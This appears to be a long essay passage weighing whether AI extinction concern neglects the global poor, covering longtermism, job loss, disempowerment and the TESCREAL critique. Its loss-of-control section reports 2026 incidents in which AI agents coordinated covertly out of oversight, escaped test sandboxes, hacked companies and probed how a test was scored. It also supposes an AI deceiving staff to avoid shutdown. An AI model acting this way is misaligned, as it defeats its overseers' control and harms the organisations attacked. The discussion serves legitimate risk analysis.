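Singh and Vale wrote their essay for the AI Now Institute, an American research organization that studies AI's social effects. They start from much the same vulnerabilities but give priority to present harms. In their view, exposure and vulnerability help determine whether a threat is existential, so something a rich society would survive could threaten a poor one's survival.

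They cite a United Nations panel's report that armed forces in Libya had used weapons that could find targets after launch. They also fear that chatbots will replace call-centre workers in places like the Philippines, and that AI will add to the mining and electronic waste that already burden the South. The evidence is uneven. Human-operated drones caused some of the civilian deaths they cite, so the figures don't show how many people AI killed. Their call-centre figures don't count lost jobs. They measure how often companies used bots, which rose from under 10% of the time before COVID-19 to almost 25% in 2021.

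Abungu and colleagues could accept all these examples. The two groups differ over a further premise, about how likely and how near the future danger is. Singh and Vale call AI apocalypses "far-off", while Abungu and colleagues expect the relevant systems soon and think they will be much more dangerous than today's. The formula for risk shows why shared concern about vulnerability cannot settle the matter. For any one population, the future danger compares with the present one as follows:

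R<sub>future</sub> ÷ R<sub>present</sub> = (H<sub>future</sub> × E<sub>future</sub> × V<sub>future</sub>) ÷ (H<sub>present</sub> × E<sub>present</sub> × V<sub>present</sub>)

If poverty makes people eight times as vulnerable to both dangers, it makes both risks worse without changing which is larger.

Extinction is an exception, because poverty could not make it worse. Suppose the expected loss from present harms is 1 unit for a comfortable person and 8 for a poor person, while the expected loss from extinction is 5 for each. Extinction is then the greater threat to the comfortable person but not to the poor one, even if they agree about every probability. Singh and Vale do not make this argument, but it supports their ranking better than unequal vulnerability alone does. It would fail if the expected loss from extinction were above 8.

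### An AI-assisted pandemic

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes the worry that AI systems could advise groups that could not otherwise develop biological weapons. A deliberate attack or a laboratory leak could then cause a pandemic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would give novices this kind of help. The experts found it hard to judge how much practical obstacles still hinder people who want such weapons.

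Where the deaths began would depend on who released the disease. A group attacking a powerful government might choose a rich capital, a leak would start near a laboratory, and a faction in a civil war might strike its neighbours. Air travel would probably carry the disease to other well-connected cities before it reached remote villages. None of this is a reason to expect the disease to reach poor people in general first.

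In a pandemic caused by AI, the poor would probably die at the highest rates. As during COVID-19, crowded homes would make isolation difficult, and rich countries would probably get vaccines first. People who live on each day's earnings also cannot stay away from work for long.

But a designed disease might narrow the gap between rich and poor. Abungu and colleagues fear that AI could help people make diseases that resist treatment. If no drug worked, better hospitals would give the rich less of an advantage. Wealth could still protect them in other ways, as it seems to have done in the 1918 flu pandemic. If the disease spread faster than anyone could respond, the rich would have less time to use their wealth to protect themselves.

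### An AI-assisted war

The claim that the poor would suffer first is more convincing for wars like those of the past three decades. Africa alone had about 31 conflicts involving governments in 2020, and more than 50 conflicts between other armed groups in 2017. People in these places would already be living in a war zone when more capable weapons arrived.

Abungu and colleagues describe how AI could make such wars worse. A government that sends machines instead of soldiers risks fewer of its own people, so it faces less opposition at home to starting a war. Self-aiming weapons let untrained fighters do what once took skill, and drone swarms let a small force attack on a large scale. Automated systems could also mistake an accident for an attack and respond before a person could stop them.

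A lack of expertise and computing power might not keep armies and rebels in poor countries from using AI weapons, because they would not have to build the weapons themselves. Foreign governments already arm factions in wars such as Sudan's, fighters can adapt commercial drones, and prices are likely to fall. Rich countries could also use AI weapons directly against people in poorer ones, which is Singh and Vale's main military concern.

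Less advanced AI systems can also be dangerous. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) criticizes rules that apply only to AI systems trained with very large amounts of computing power. Such rules miss smaller, specialized tools, including the surveillance systems that companies export to African, Southeast Asian and Latin American states. Governments there can use these tools to suppress dissent long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

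A war between great powers would follow a different order. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* describes how an AI arms race could make conflict between the leading states more likely. If they used nuclear weapons, many of the first deaths would be in rich countries, and hunger would kill people elsewhere later. The unequal-impact reply therefore works better for the many small wars AI might worsen than for a great-power war, which could kill the most people.

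### A sudden loss of control

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for a loss of control to occur, AI systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave them the opportunity. The danger of a setting depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access, and what its owners permit it to do. For example, an AI agent that manages cloud computers can do far more damage than a customer service chatbot.

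These conditions suggest that the trouble would start in rich, highly connected places. More than half of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore use AI, compared with fewer than a tenth in many lower-income economies. These figures measure personal use, so they only roughly indicate how much power organizations have given AI.

Events in 2026 provided some direct evidence. The safety report, published in February and based on research from before December 2025, judged that AI agents could not yet operate on their own for long enough to cause a loss of control. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had coordinated the attack on a message board that OpenAI had not authorized. InfoQ's *Independent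 Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reported that about 700 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another.

Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks report in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (2026) that Anthropic's agents had also reached the internet from supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies. By 9 September, Anthropic had disclosed four break-ins during cybersecurity tests, which it describes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

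The victims of these attacks were technology companies and other organizations with connected systems, so poor people were not the first to be hit. This is limited evidence about a real catastrophe because the agents were taking cybersecurity tests, which influenced what they attacked. Those at Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test. A system with other aims might attack a power grid. Still, software can directly attack only what it can reach, and a family that grows its own food without electricity has very little it can reach.

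Many of the world's poor, unlike that family, live in cities and buy imported food. They can depend indirectly on computers, such as those that run ports and banks. Bales gives the example of WannaCry, a cyberattack that cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. A rich country could cover that cost more easily than a poor one, where patients might also have no other hospital to go to.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that shared infrastructure and supply chains expose even well-governed countries to AI failures elsewhere, but that countries using AI built by others are especially vulnerable because they have less power to inspect or repair it. A large cyberattack could therefore hit rich countries first and the urban poor hardest, while doing less immediate harm to some of the world's poorest people.

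The claim that the poor would be harmed first is even weaker for a deliberate AI takeover. If a system were trying to avoid being shut down, as Abungu and colleagues fear, it would gain the most from disabling or deceiving AI companies' staff, data-centre operators and powerful governments, because they would be the most able to stop it. Remote communities might survive longer because they posed no threat, but the system could still take their land later or make the planet uninhabitable.

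### Jobs in outsourcing countries

AI could also harm people by taking away their work. Abungu and colleagues expect this to happen in two stages. AI would first replace or assist people who do mental work, including the telephone sales and computer support that rich countries buy from poorer ones. If robots then became good and cheap enough, companies might also move manufacturing back to rich countries, closing the route by which many countries have tried to escape poverty.

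The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives mixed evidence on whose jobs are at risk. About 60% of jobs in advanced economies are highly exposed to AI, compared with 40% in emerging ones. "Exposed" means that AI can do or assist with some of the tasks, so an exposed worker may become more productive instead of losing the job.

The figures allow a rough test of the unequal-impact reply. Suppose AI eliminated one in ten exposed jobs everywhere. Six of every 100 workers in advanced economies would lose their jobs, compared with four in emerging economies. The total harm per 100 workers would be greater in emerging economies only if each lost job did more than one and a half times as much damage there (6 ÷ 4 = 1.5). That seems likely where workers have few savings and no unemployment benefit, although a larger share of workers would still lose their jobs in advanced economies.

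Slow AI adoption in their own country does little to protect outsourcing workers. A call-centre worker in Manila can lose her job because a company in Ohio adopts AI, even if no employer in Manila uses it. The safety report warns that AI may reduce the incentive to send services abroad. It also cites an estimate that AI could raise growth more than twice as much in advanced economies as in low-income ones.

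So far the measured effects are smaller than these warnings suggest. National studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect on total employment, though other research found fewer jobs for young workers in occupations exposed to AI. On one online platform, writing jobs fell by 2% in the four months after ChatGPT's release and writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2%. Another study found that demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24%. Data on AI use by occupation are especially scarce outside the United States, so this evidence cannot show whether losses are heavy in the Philippines or India.

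Lechuga López and Lara question whether job loss is the main danger for the poorest. They expect office workers in highly digital workplaces to lose their jobs early, because computers already record and standardize what they do. Street traders and small farmers would be harder to replace. But AI systems that decide who gets credit, insurance or contracts might reject these people for lack of digital records. Each rejection would leave them with fewer transactions to record, making the next rejection more likely.

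This mechanism depends more on a person's position within their country than on which country they live in. Lechuga López and Lara expect well-connected elites in the Global South to remain part of an AI-run economy while poorer citizens fall out of it. Many of the poorest already live without bank loans or insurance, so they might have less to lose at first than a small exporter.

### A slow loss of human influence

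Large enough job losses could weaken people's influence over society as a whole. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI did the work and produced the tax revenue, those institutions could neglect people without harm to themselves, even if no AI rebelled.

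They compare the result to a rentier state, a country whose government is funded by income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on its citizens. Such a government can keep the army and the elite loyal by sharing the money with them, and it has less need to listen to everyone else. AI could put many governments in this position while giving them better tools for stopping protests.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably but control a shrinking share of the economy and its decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues mainly contrast humans with machines, so working out which humans would lose first requires further argument.

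People who live on wages would lose income before people who own shares in AI companies. Governments might tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but only if they could tax those profits. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) explains that a handful of rich countries hold most of the advanced chips and host the vast majority of leading AI companies. An American who lost her job might therefore receive a share of American AI profits, while a Filipino in the same position would need foreign aid or a new kind of tax that let his government collect money when people in the Philippines used AI.

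Kulveit and colleagues warn that people who depend on such payments from the state for their income lose leverage over it. This would be especially dangerous where courts and elections are already weak.

The clearest case of the poor suffering first is an extreme one, in which AI-run companies might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, driving up the price of necessities. Suppose a year's food costs $500 per person and the price rises fivefold to $2,500. Someone living on $1,000 a year couldn't buy enough food, while someone with an income of $20,000 would spend an eighth of it. Hunger would reach the poorest people first, then those with higher incomes. Farmers who ate their own crops could escape hunger for a time if they kept their land, but the companies would be bidding for that land too.

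Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that disempowerment would proceed so smoothly. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe the forces that reinforce it but leave out those that would slow it, such as political resistance. People who saw their livelihoods disappearing would organize, governments would respond in different ways, and AI would spread at different speeds. Fear of AI might cause serious conflict before the technology could do everything people feared.

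This objection makes the slow scenario less certain, and it makes it harder to tell who would suffer first. Workers with strong unions and responsive governments could better protect themselves, which favours many rich countries. But late adopters of AI could learn from early adopters' mistakes. Poor countries could benefit from this only if the damage did not reach them through trade first.

### When several harms arrive together

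The scenarios so far treat each danger separately. Bales considers what would happen if they overlapped, which he calls a polycrisis. He assumes that power stays spread among many people and institutions, that change is slow enough for humans to respond, and that no AI system tries to take over the world in pursuit of an insatiable goal. Even then, AI could cause cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and new weapons, and together these might do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

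Every emergency uses up some of a society's ability to deal with the next. If a cyberattack shuts down hospital computers during an epidemic, a health ministry that can manage three emergencies at once can respond to both, but a ministry that can manage only one has to neglect something. A small difference in their ability to handle a single crisis can become a large difference in deaths when two happen together. Rich countries have limits too, and COVID-19 at its worst left Britain's health system with little spare capacity.

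Bales describes three ways a polycrisis could become an existential catastrophe. A small group might gain lasting power over everyone else, people might hand over so many decisions that nobody is in charge, or a weakened society might fail to stop an AI takeover. He presents these as possibilities worth studying and does not estimate how likely they are. The case for unequal harm is stronger for the years before these outcomes than for the outcomes themselves, especially if an AI takeover ended in extinction.

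Unequal harm could also make the catastrophe more likely. Bales points out that rich people can pay for private hospitals and live in guarded neighbourhoods, so they may notice AI's damage late and have little reason to stop it. If AI harmed the poor first, the people best placed to prevent a wider disaster might not see those early deaths as their concern. In the risk formula, low vulnerability among the powerful could therefore raise the probability of the hazard for everyone.

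## Is concern about extinction a concern for everyone equally?

Rich people can buy private hospitals and guarded neighbourhoods, but these wouldn't save them from a catastrophe that killed everybody. That is the appeal of the universalist reply that, as Hinton put it, everyone is in the same boat. This reply can mean that extinction would reach everyone, that every life counts equally in deciding what to prevent, or that everyone could endorse making the prevention of extinction a priority. Any of these claims can be true without the others. For example, an asteroid large enough to kill everybody would kill the poor even if the astronomers watching for it cared only about themselves.

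### How the gap between rich and poor changes with severity

Extinction would by definition affect everyone, but a disaster just short of it might not. To illustrate how much difference this makes, the table gives hypothetical death rates for three disasters in a world of 1 billion rich people and 7 billion poor people. The rates don't describe any particular danger.

| | Lesser disaster | Near-extinction | Extinction |
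|---|---|---|---|
| Rich people killed | 0.5% | 90% | 100% |
| Poor people killed | 2% | 97% | 100% |
| Poor death rate ÷ rich death rate | 4 | 1.08 | 1 |
| Rich survival rate ÷ poor survival rate | 1.02 | 3.3 | No survivors |
| Extra deaths per 1,000 poor people | 15 | 70 | 0 |
| Rich people's share of the survivors | 13% | 32% | No survivors |

In the lesser disaster, the poor die at four times the rate of the rich, although nearly everyone in both groups survives. In the near-extinction, the death rates almost match, but 10% of the rich survive compared with 3% of the poor, so a rich person is more than three times as likely to live. The rich also grow from an eighth of humanity to almost a third of the survivors, which would give them more say in how people rebuilt, and both advantages disappear only if everyone dies.

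The unequal-impact reply therefore applies to the lesser disaster, and it can apply to the near-extinction too if its supporters address who survives. The claim that everyone shares the same fate is strictly true only of extinction. Hinton's comparison with a nuclear war that everyone loses blurs this distinction, because some people can lose more than others in such a war.

An equal chance of extinction can rank differently among the dangers that rich and poor people face, as child mortality rates illustrate. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) cites World Bank figures showing that in 2024, 40.8 children per 1,000 births died before the age of five in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 5.1 in high-income ones. If the chance of extinction over the next five years were 1%, or 10 in 1,000, it would be about twice the risk of death from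 everything else for a newborn in a high-income country, and about a quarter of that risk for a newborn in a poorer one.

Parents in the poorer country could reasonably want vaccines and clean water first without valuing their child's survival any less. Removing the extinction risk would save as many children per 1,000 in their country as in the richer one. The figures are a reason to rank child health above extinction risk, but they don't show that AI's present harms should rank above it, because most of the child deaths they count have nothing to do with AI.

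### Does counting lives equally favour the poor?

In *Longtermist political philosophy*, Barrett and Schmidt describe a common belief that everyone's welfare matters equally, regardless of race, gender, class or where they live. By this standard, preventing extinction is valuable largely because so many people would otherwise die. Most of those people would not be rich, and in the imaginary world above, seven in eight would be poor.

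Many critics want more than for every life to count equally. Someone who counts lives equally sees no difference between saving a thousand bankers and saving a thousand labourers, but someone who gives priority to the worst off would save the labourers. Bristow and colleagues found that researchers on present harms lean towards helping the worst off, so these researchers can reject the universalist reply without thinking that anyone's life counts for less.

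Whittaker and Torres make a different complaint. They doubt that people who are alarmed about extinction count lives equally at all.

Whittaker explained her objection in an interview on a podcast that Slate (2023) first aired on 12 May, ten days after Hinton spoke to CNN. In a passage quoted in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she said that some arguments about existential risk imply waiting until "the people who are most privileged now" are under threat. Her reasoning can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

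1. AI already threatens or harms many low-wage workers, Black people, women, disabled people and people in countries on the verge of climate catastrophe.
2. People who focus on existential risk would have society wait for a threat that includes the most privileged before it considers a risk big enough to care about.
3. Waiting in this way implies that threats to other people do not matter until the most privileged share them.
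4. Therefore, the focus on existential risk implies that the threats to people AI already harms do not matter yet.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the first and third are hard to dispute. The second is doubtful because giving one danger priority doesn't require neglecting the rest. A hospital that treats heart attacks before broken arms still treats broken arms. But if it had staff for only one kind of patient, people with broken arms would wait indefinitely, and Whittaker's description would be fair. Her second premise therefore depends partly on how scarce attention and money are.

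A threat to all 8 billion people includes both the most privileged person in the world and the poorest. Whittaker assumes that such a threat seems more urgent because it includes the privileged. It may instead seem more urgent because of how many people it includes, and the privileged are a small part of that number.

Torres makes a stronger claim than Whittaker. Whittaker said only that the implication lay in the structure of the argument, "maybe not out loud". Torres, quoted by HOLO, makes a claim about motive, saying that extinction would directly affect the elite, "which is why they care".

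Torres's explanation and the one based on numbers make different predictions about two imaginary diseases. One would kill 7 billion people and spare the richest billion, and the other would kill only the richest million. If self-interest drives the alarm, wealthy people should worry more about the second. If the number of deaths drives it, they should worry far more about the first. No real disease divides people so neatly, but some kill many poor people and very few rich ones, and donors have to decide whether to spend money on them.

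### What the same donors give to global health

Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is a useful test because it funds both kinds of work. The billionaires Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz started it. In *Democratising Risk*, the existential risk researchers Cremer and Kemp (2021) calculated that it had made $196 million in grants concerning potential risks from AI by December 2021, though not all of these were about existential risk. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed another $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024.

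Coefficient Giving also spends heavily on problems that hardly threaten its founders. In 2025 it directed over $1 billion across all its causes, according to Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). That year it approved more than $400 million in grants to improve the lives of people and farm animals, according to its *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026). In December 2025 it committed $175 million for 2026 to programmes recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the cheapest reliable ways to save and improve lives. It later raised that commitment to $1 billion.

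Much of GiveWell's work concerns malaria, missed vaccinations and other causes of death that are rare in rich countries. A donor who cared only about dangers that could reach the rich would have no reason to fund this work or to pay for improving the lives of chickens. Torres's explanation is therefore a poor fit for a donor who does both. The explanation based on numbers fits better, because someone who counts lives may both fear extinction and buy mosquito nets.

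Financial interest is another possible motive. To limit it, Coefficient Giving announced in October 2026 that any shares it gained by investing in AI and biosecurity companies would go directly to the Against Malaria Foundation.

Coefficient Giving described the increase to $1 billion as a "one-off surge", made because it expected other donors to give much more soon, so the figure overstates its usual spending. The grants also come from only one organization, and they are not evidence about the motives of company executives who signed the 2023 letter on extinction, some of whom may give nothing to global health.

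More importantly for Whittaker, paying for mosquito nets does not help people harmed by AI. A man in Detroit arrested because of faulty face recognition gains nothing from a malaria programme in Nigeria. A donor who counts lives might pass over his case because it involves no deaths and because nets save more people for the same money. That reasoning has nothing to do with the privileged, but the man would still go without help. The example therefore counts less against Whittaker's complaint about neglect than against Torres's account of motive.

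### If future people count too

The principle that every life counts equally raises a harder objection when it includes people who don't exist yet. Barrett and Schmidt suggest that how much a person's welfare matters arguably doesn't depend on when they live, just as it doesn't depend on where they live. They point out that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which would leave humans another 700,000 years. At 100 million births a year, 70 trillion people would be born in that time, or nearly 9,000 for each person alive now.

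Philosophers call the resulting view longtermism. Its strong form holds that the most important feature of our actions is their effect on the far future. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) acknowledges that adopting this view would change many of society's current priorities.

Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk*, a revised version of their earlier paper, that the usual definitions of existential risk build this concern for the future into the study of catastrophe. They write that in all these definitions the tragedy is the loss of future value, not "the suffering or loss of existing humans".

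Cremer and Kemp call the tradition behind these definitions the techno-utopian approach and describe three beliefs that support it: strong longtermism; transhumanism, the hope that technology will turn people into beings with longer and richer lives; and total utilitarianism, on which the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being, so that adding happy people makes the world better. They say Bostrom's original definition would class another billion years of sustainable, equitable human life without major technological progress as an existential catastrophe, in the same category as a nuclear war that killed everyone.

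People who are poor now could count for very little in calculations that include future lives. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future people, which assumes that humans never leave Earth. An action that reduced the probability of extinction by one in a billion would then save, on average, 10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>−9</sup> = 10 million future lives. GiveWell estimates that 4.33 million children under five died in low- and lower-middle-income countries in 2024. By this calculation, a reduction in risk too small to detect would be worth more than saving all of those children.

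The same reasoning gives less weight to the disasters most likely to hit the poor hardest. If a famine killed 2 billion people but the survivors rebuilt, nearly all of the future's value would remain. Cremer and Kemp object that Bostrom's earliest definition gives such a disaster comparatively little moral consideration. Defenders who rely on this definition can't easily also argue that AI is worrying because lesser catastrophes would devastate poor countries.

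In Truthdig, Torres cites a Twitter exchange in which someone asked Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AGI would kill everyone, how many people could be allowed to die to prevent it. Yudkowsky replied that there should be enough survivors to form "a viable reproductive population, with room to spare", because humanity would then still have a chance of reaching the stars. By that reasoning, the survivors matter mainly as the founders of a future civilization, though someone who expects AGI to kill all 8 billion people could also accept a very high toll simply to save the rest.

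### Can a more neutral definition answer this?

Belfield (2021), in *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, agrees with many of the criticisms of Bostrom but argues that they don't apply to later versions of longtermism. His example is the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which defines existential risk as the risk of destroying humanity's potential but doesn't specify what that potential is. Ord wants humanity to make itself safe first and then take time for a "Long Reflection", in which people would decide together what to do with the future. They could choose never to leave Earth or alter human nature. Belfield also argues that longtermism doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 6, and Belfield thinks that good policies could reduce the risk by 1 to 10%.

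A commenter on Belfield's post pointed out that donations cannot guarantee those policies. Fifty million dollars might raise the chance of a strong arms control agreement by only a few percentage points. If the agreement would cut existential risk by 1 percentage point and the money made it 1 percentage point more likely, the donation would reduce the risk by 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Donors comparing particular grants therefore still have to weigh small probabilities, although this one is far larger than one in a billion.

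More fundamentally, Cremer and Kemp argue that nobody can identify threats to humanity's potential without first having some idea of what that potential is. Under Ord's plan, people would therefore have to make the most important judgments before the Long Reflection began. Cremer and Kemp note that Ord treats a permanent return to life without farming as an existential catastrophe, but people who care most about equality or freedom might not agree.

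This reply is convincing for outcomes such as stagnation or permanent collapse, which can't be assessed without judging what makes a future good. It is much weaker against concern about extinction, because people with very different hopes for the future all need someone to be alive in it.

### The disputed passage on rich and poor countries

Longtermism has also led at least one philosopher to suggest that saving lives in rich countries may matter more than saving lives in poor ones. In his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) argues that what matters most from a global perspective is how our descendants develop over the coming millions, billions and trillions of years. He separates the immediate benefit of a good act from its ripple effects. Curing a child's blindness gives the child a better life, but the child may also become a more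 productive worker, and the parents gain time for other things. Those benefits help other people in turn, and Beckstead suggests that over enough generations they could add up to more than the benefit to the child.

He then argues that saving a life in a rich country may have larger ripple effects, because rich countries produce more innovation and their workers are more productive. It now seems more plausible to him that saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. Torres cited the passage in a short 2021 book that accused longtermism of reinforcing white privilege, and Belfield wrote his post in response to that book.

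Beckstead says at the start of his thesis that by "important" he means only good or bad consequences for the world. He sets aside questions of justice, special obligations and how much one generation should sacrifice for another. He also says he doesn't have great confidence in his main claim, which he calls unconventional, or in the speculative arguments for it.

"Other things being equal" is an especially large qualification, because saving a life costs far more in a rich country than in a poor one. If it costs 100 times as much, the ripple effects would have to make the life in the rich country more than 100 times as important for a donor to do more good by spending the money there. Julia Wise, who corresponded with Beckstead when he was a graduate student, recalled in a comment on Belfield's post that he knew about this difference in cost and gave a tenth of his stipend to global poverty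 charities. Muehlhauser (2013), in *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, notes that Beckstead had also been director of research at Giving What We Can, which encouraged people to give to such charities.

Those facts are good evidence about Beckstead's character but do not make the passage correct. Another commenter, who supports longtermism, still found the passage very objectionable. A co-director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk defended Beckstead at length but accepted that it could reasonably be called thoughtless. He pointed out that in the twelfth century the same reasoning would have favoured people in what is now Turkey over people in war-torn Britain, since it depends on where wealth and knowledge are. He also knew of nobody who had developed the argument further.

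The twelfth-century comparison shows that the argument doesn't depend on race, but it doesn't remove the decolonial objection. Colonial rule is partly why some countries are rich and others poor today. If a donor ranked lives by the productivity of the countries people live in, those whose ancestors had been robbed would rank lower because of the robbery. Beckstead has no answer to this because he left justice out of his inquiry.

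The reasoning is also weak on its own terms. Shortly before the passage, Beckstead writes that nobody knows how far the ripple effects of ordinary actions reach, or how positive they are. Innovation in rich countries produces vaccines, but it also produces the AI systems and engineered diseases that might prevent the long future he wants to protect. The Cambridge co-director also raised the possibility that greater inequality might make the world less stable.

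Beckstead's argument is compatible with the principle that every life counts the same, since he does not say that rich people's lives have more value in themselves. But that principle guarantees little, because a donor can count two people equally and still save only the one who seems more useful to others. The further into the future a donor looks, the more easily usefulness can outweigh every other consideration.

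However, the passage compares ways of saving individual lives, while preventing extinction would save people in rich and poor countries alike. The passage's logic would be most dangerous in a disaster with survivors, where a government short of vaccine might send doses to cities full of scientists to help civilization recover and make poorer places wait.

Even committed longtermists disagree about how many decisions should depend on the far future. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney argue that the standard arguments establish only a minimal version of longtermism, not an expansive one in which the far future determines the value of our options in nearly every choice. They reach no firm conclusion about which version is more plausible. If only the minimal version is right, longtermism might not apply to many ordinary decisions, including many about helping the poor.

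### Concern about extinction without the disputed definition

People can oppose extinction without valuing 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, or any future lives at all. In Truthdig, even Torres answers "Of course you should" to the question of whether people should care if AGI might kill everyone, because they, their families and their friends would all die terrible deaths. Torres rejects prioritizing this risk mainly because Torres sees no plausible account of how AGI could kill everyone. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, quoted in Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI", and someone could sign it without any view about posthumans.

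On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, so failing to create a happy person harms no one. Beckstead accepts that his argument for the importance of the far future fails if such a view is correct. Even on this view, extinction would be terrible for everyone alive when it happened. Cremer and Kemp cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who holds that extinction is wrong because of the suffering and psychological trauma it could cause, not because it prevents future births.

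What changes without the disputed definition is how far extinction outranks other catastrophes. Compare a 1% chance that everybody dies with a 10% chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity and leaves the rest to recover. Counting only the 8 billion people alive now, the expected deaths are the same:

0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million

0.1 × 0.1 × 8 billion = 80 million

If 10<sup>16</sup> future lives also count, the expected loss from the extinction risk rises to about 0.01 × 10<sup>16</sup> = 100 trillion lives. The expected loss from the other disaster stays near 80 million, provided humanity recovers fully, so extinction now looks more than a million times as important. Past disasters suggest that the poor could make up a disproportionate share of the tenth of humanity lost in the other disaster, so they have a great deal at stake in whether future lives are counted.

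Preventing extinction can be a good use of money even if only people alive today count. Suppose that spending $10 million lowered the chance of extinction by 0.001 percentage points. The spending would save 8 billion × 0.00001 = 80,000 lives on average, at $125 each. If it lowered the chance by only a thousandth as much, each life saved would cost $125,000. No one has measured which figure is closer to the truth, so a person who cares only about the living could reasonably support or oppose the spending.

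Defenders who want the universalist reply to include today's poor therefore have a stronger case if they talk about extinction and leave out lost potential. They would have to give up the claim that almost any reduction in extinction risk, however small, outweighs almost any present good. But their concern would then rest on the lives of people who already exist, most of whom live in developing countries.

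### Could everyone endorse the priority?

Cremer and Kemp think most people would agree to avoid extinction, but expect much more disagreement about which futures are worth protecting. They cite a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers identified as consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. Total utilitarians are a small subset of that group. Transhumanists seem even less representative. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 respondents were male, and the median age of respondents was between 30 and 33.

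Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unpopular moral view can still be correct, but they argue that it's risky for a field that speaks for humanity to depend on one. Concern for future people is much more widespread than total utilitarianism, and Abungu and colleagues appeal to versions of it in traditions of the Global South. But people can care about their descendants without being committed to creating as many of them as possible.

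People can also agree that extinction would be terrible without making its prevention their top priority. They might think it too unlikely, or face more immediate dangers, like the parents choosing between vaccines and a lower risk of extinction. They may also disagree about what to do. Cremer and Kemp note that Bostrom has explored extreme, ubiquitous surveillance as a way to stop individuals from using civilization-ending technology. Someone who has lived under a police state could want humanity to survive and still consider such surveillance worse than the risk.

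Researchers have barely tested how widely people would endorse prioritizing existential risk. The studies that Cremer and Kemp describe found some overlap between the public's intuitions and those of researchers on existential risk, but the answers depended heavily on how the questions were framed. According to Cremer and Kemp, journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's 1 in 6 as the chance that humanity will go extinct, when his estimate also covers permanent collapse and lasting dystopia. Someone who endorsed the priority because of those reports would have misunderstood what it covers.

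## Does it matter who first raised the alarm about extinction?

Bostrom and Ord, who did much to shape how scholars define and estimate existential risk, belong to a network of overlapping movements with wealthy supporters in the technology industry. Gebru and Torres argue that this network descends from eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by influencing who has children. Those who defend the concern about extinction reply that a belief's source does not settle whether it is true, so this history would not disprove the concern even if it discredited the people who popularized it.

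### The history that Gebru and Torres trace

Gebru and Torres made their case in *The TESCREAL bundle*, a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*. The acronym stands for the seven movements in the table, which draws on a summary of their paper by Globaia, a group that makes visual guides to research.

| Movement | Central idea | Link to eugenics, according to Gebru and Torres |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to become more than human | Julian Huxley, who popularized the word in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962 |
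| Extropianism | Intelligence and lifespan can grow without limit through technology and free markets | Leading members ranked races by intelligence on its mailing list in 1996 |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will surpass people and transform history | Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk lists "dysgenic pressures" as a danger |
| Cosmism | Posthumans and AI should spread through space and remake the universe | Ben Goertzel, who co-wrote the first book on AGI, wanted a "transhuman" AGI to succeed humanity |
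| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better | Members are preoccupied with IQ, and some cite Charles Murray, known for his claims about race and intelligence |
| Effective altruism | Evidence and calculation show how to do the most good | The Centre for Effective Altruism tested a score that rated people partly by IQ |
| Longtermism | The far future matters more than almost anything today | It counts becoming posthuman as central to humanity's potential |

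"Dysgenic pressures" refers to the supposed danger that less intelligent people will have more children than more intelligent ones. Early eugenicists greatly feared this, and Bostrom listed it alongside nuclear war and a takeover by superintelligence.

Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics. In the first, eugenicists encouraged some people to have children and tried to stop others, hoping to change the population over many generations. Supporters of the second hope to use genetic engineering and other technologies to change people within one generation. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with Gebru, Torres describes transhumanism as a "liberal eugenics" meant to avoid the coercion of the first wave. Torres doubts it would remain liberal in practice.

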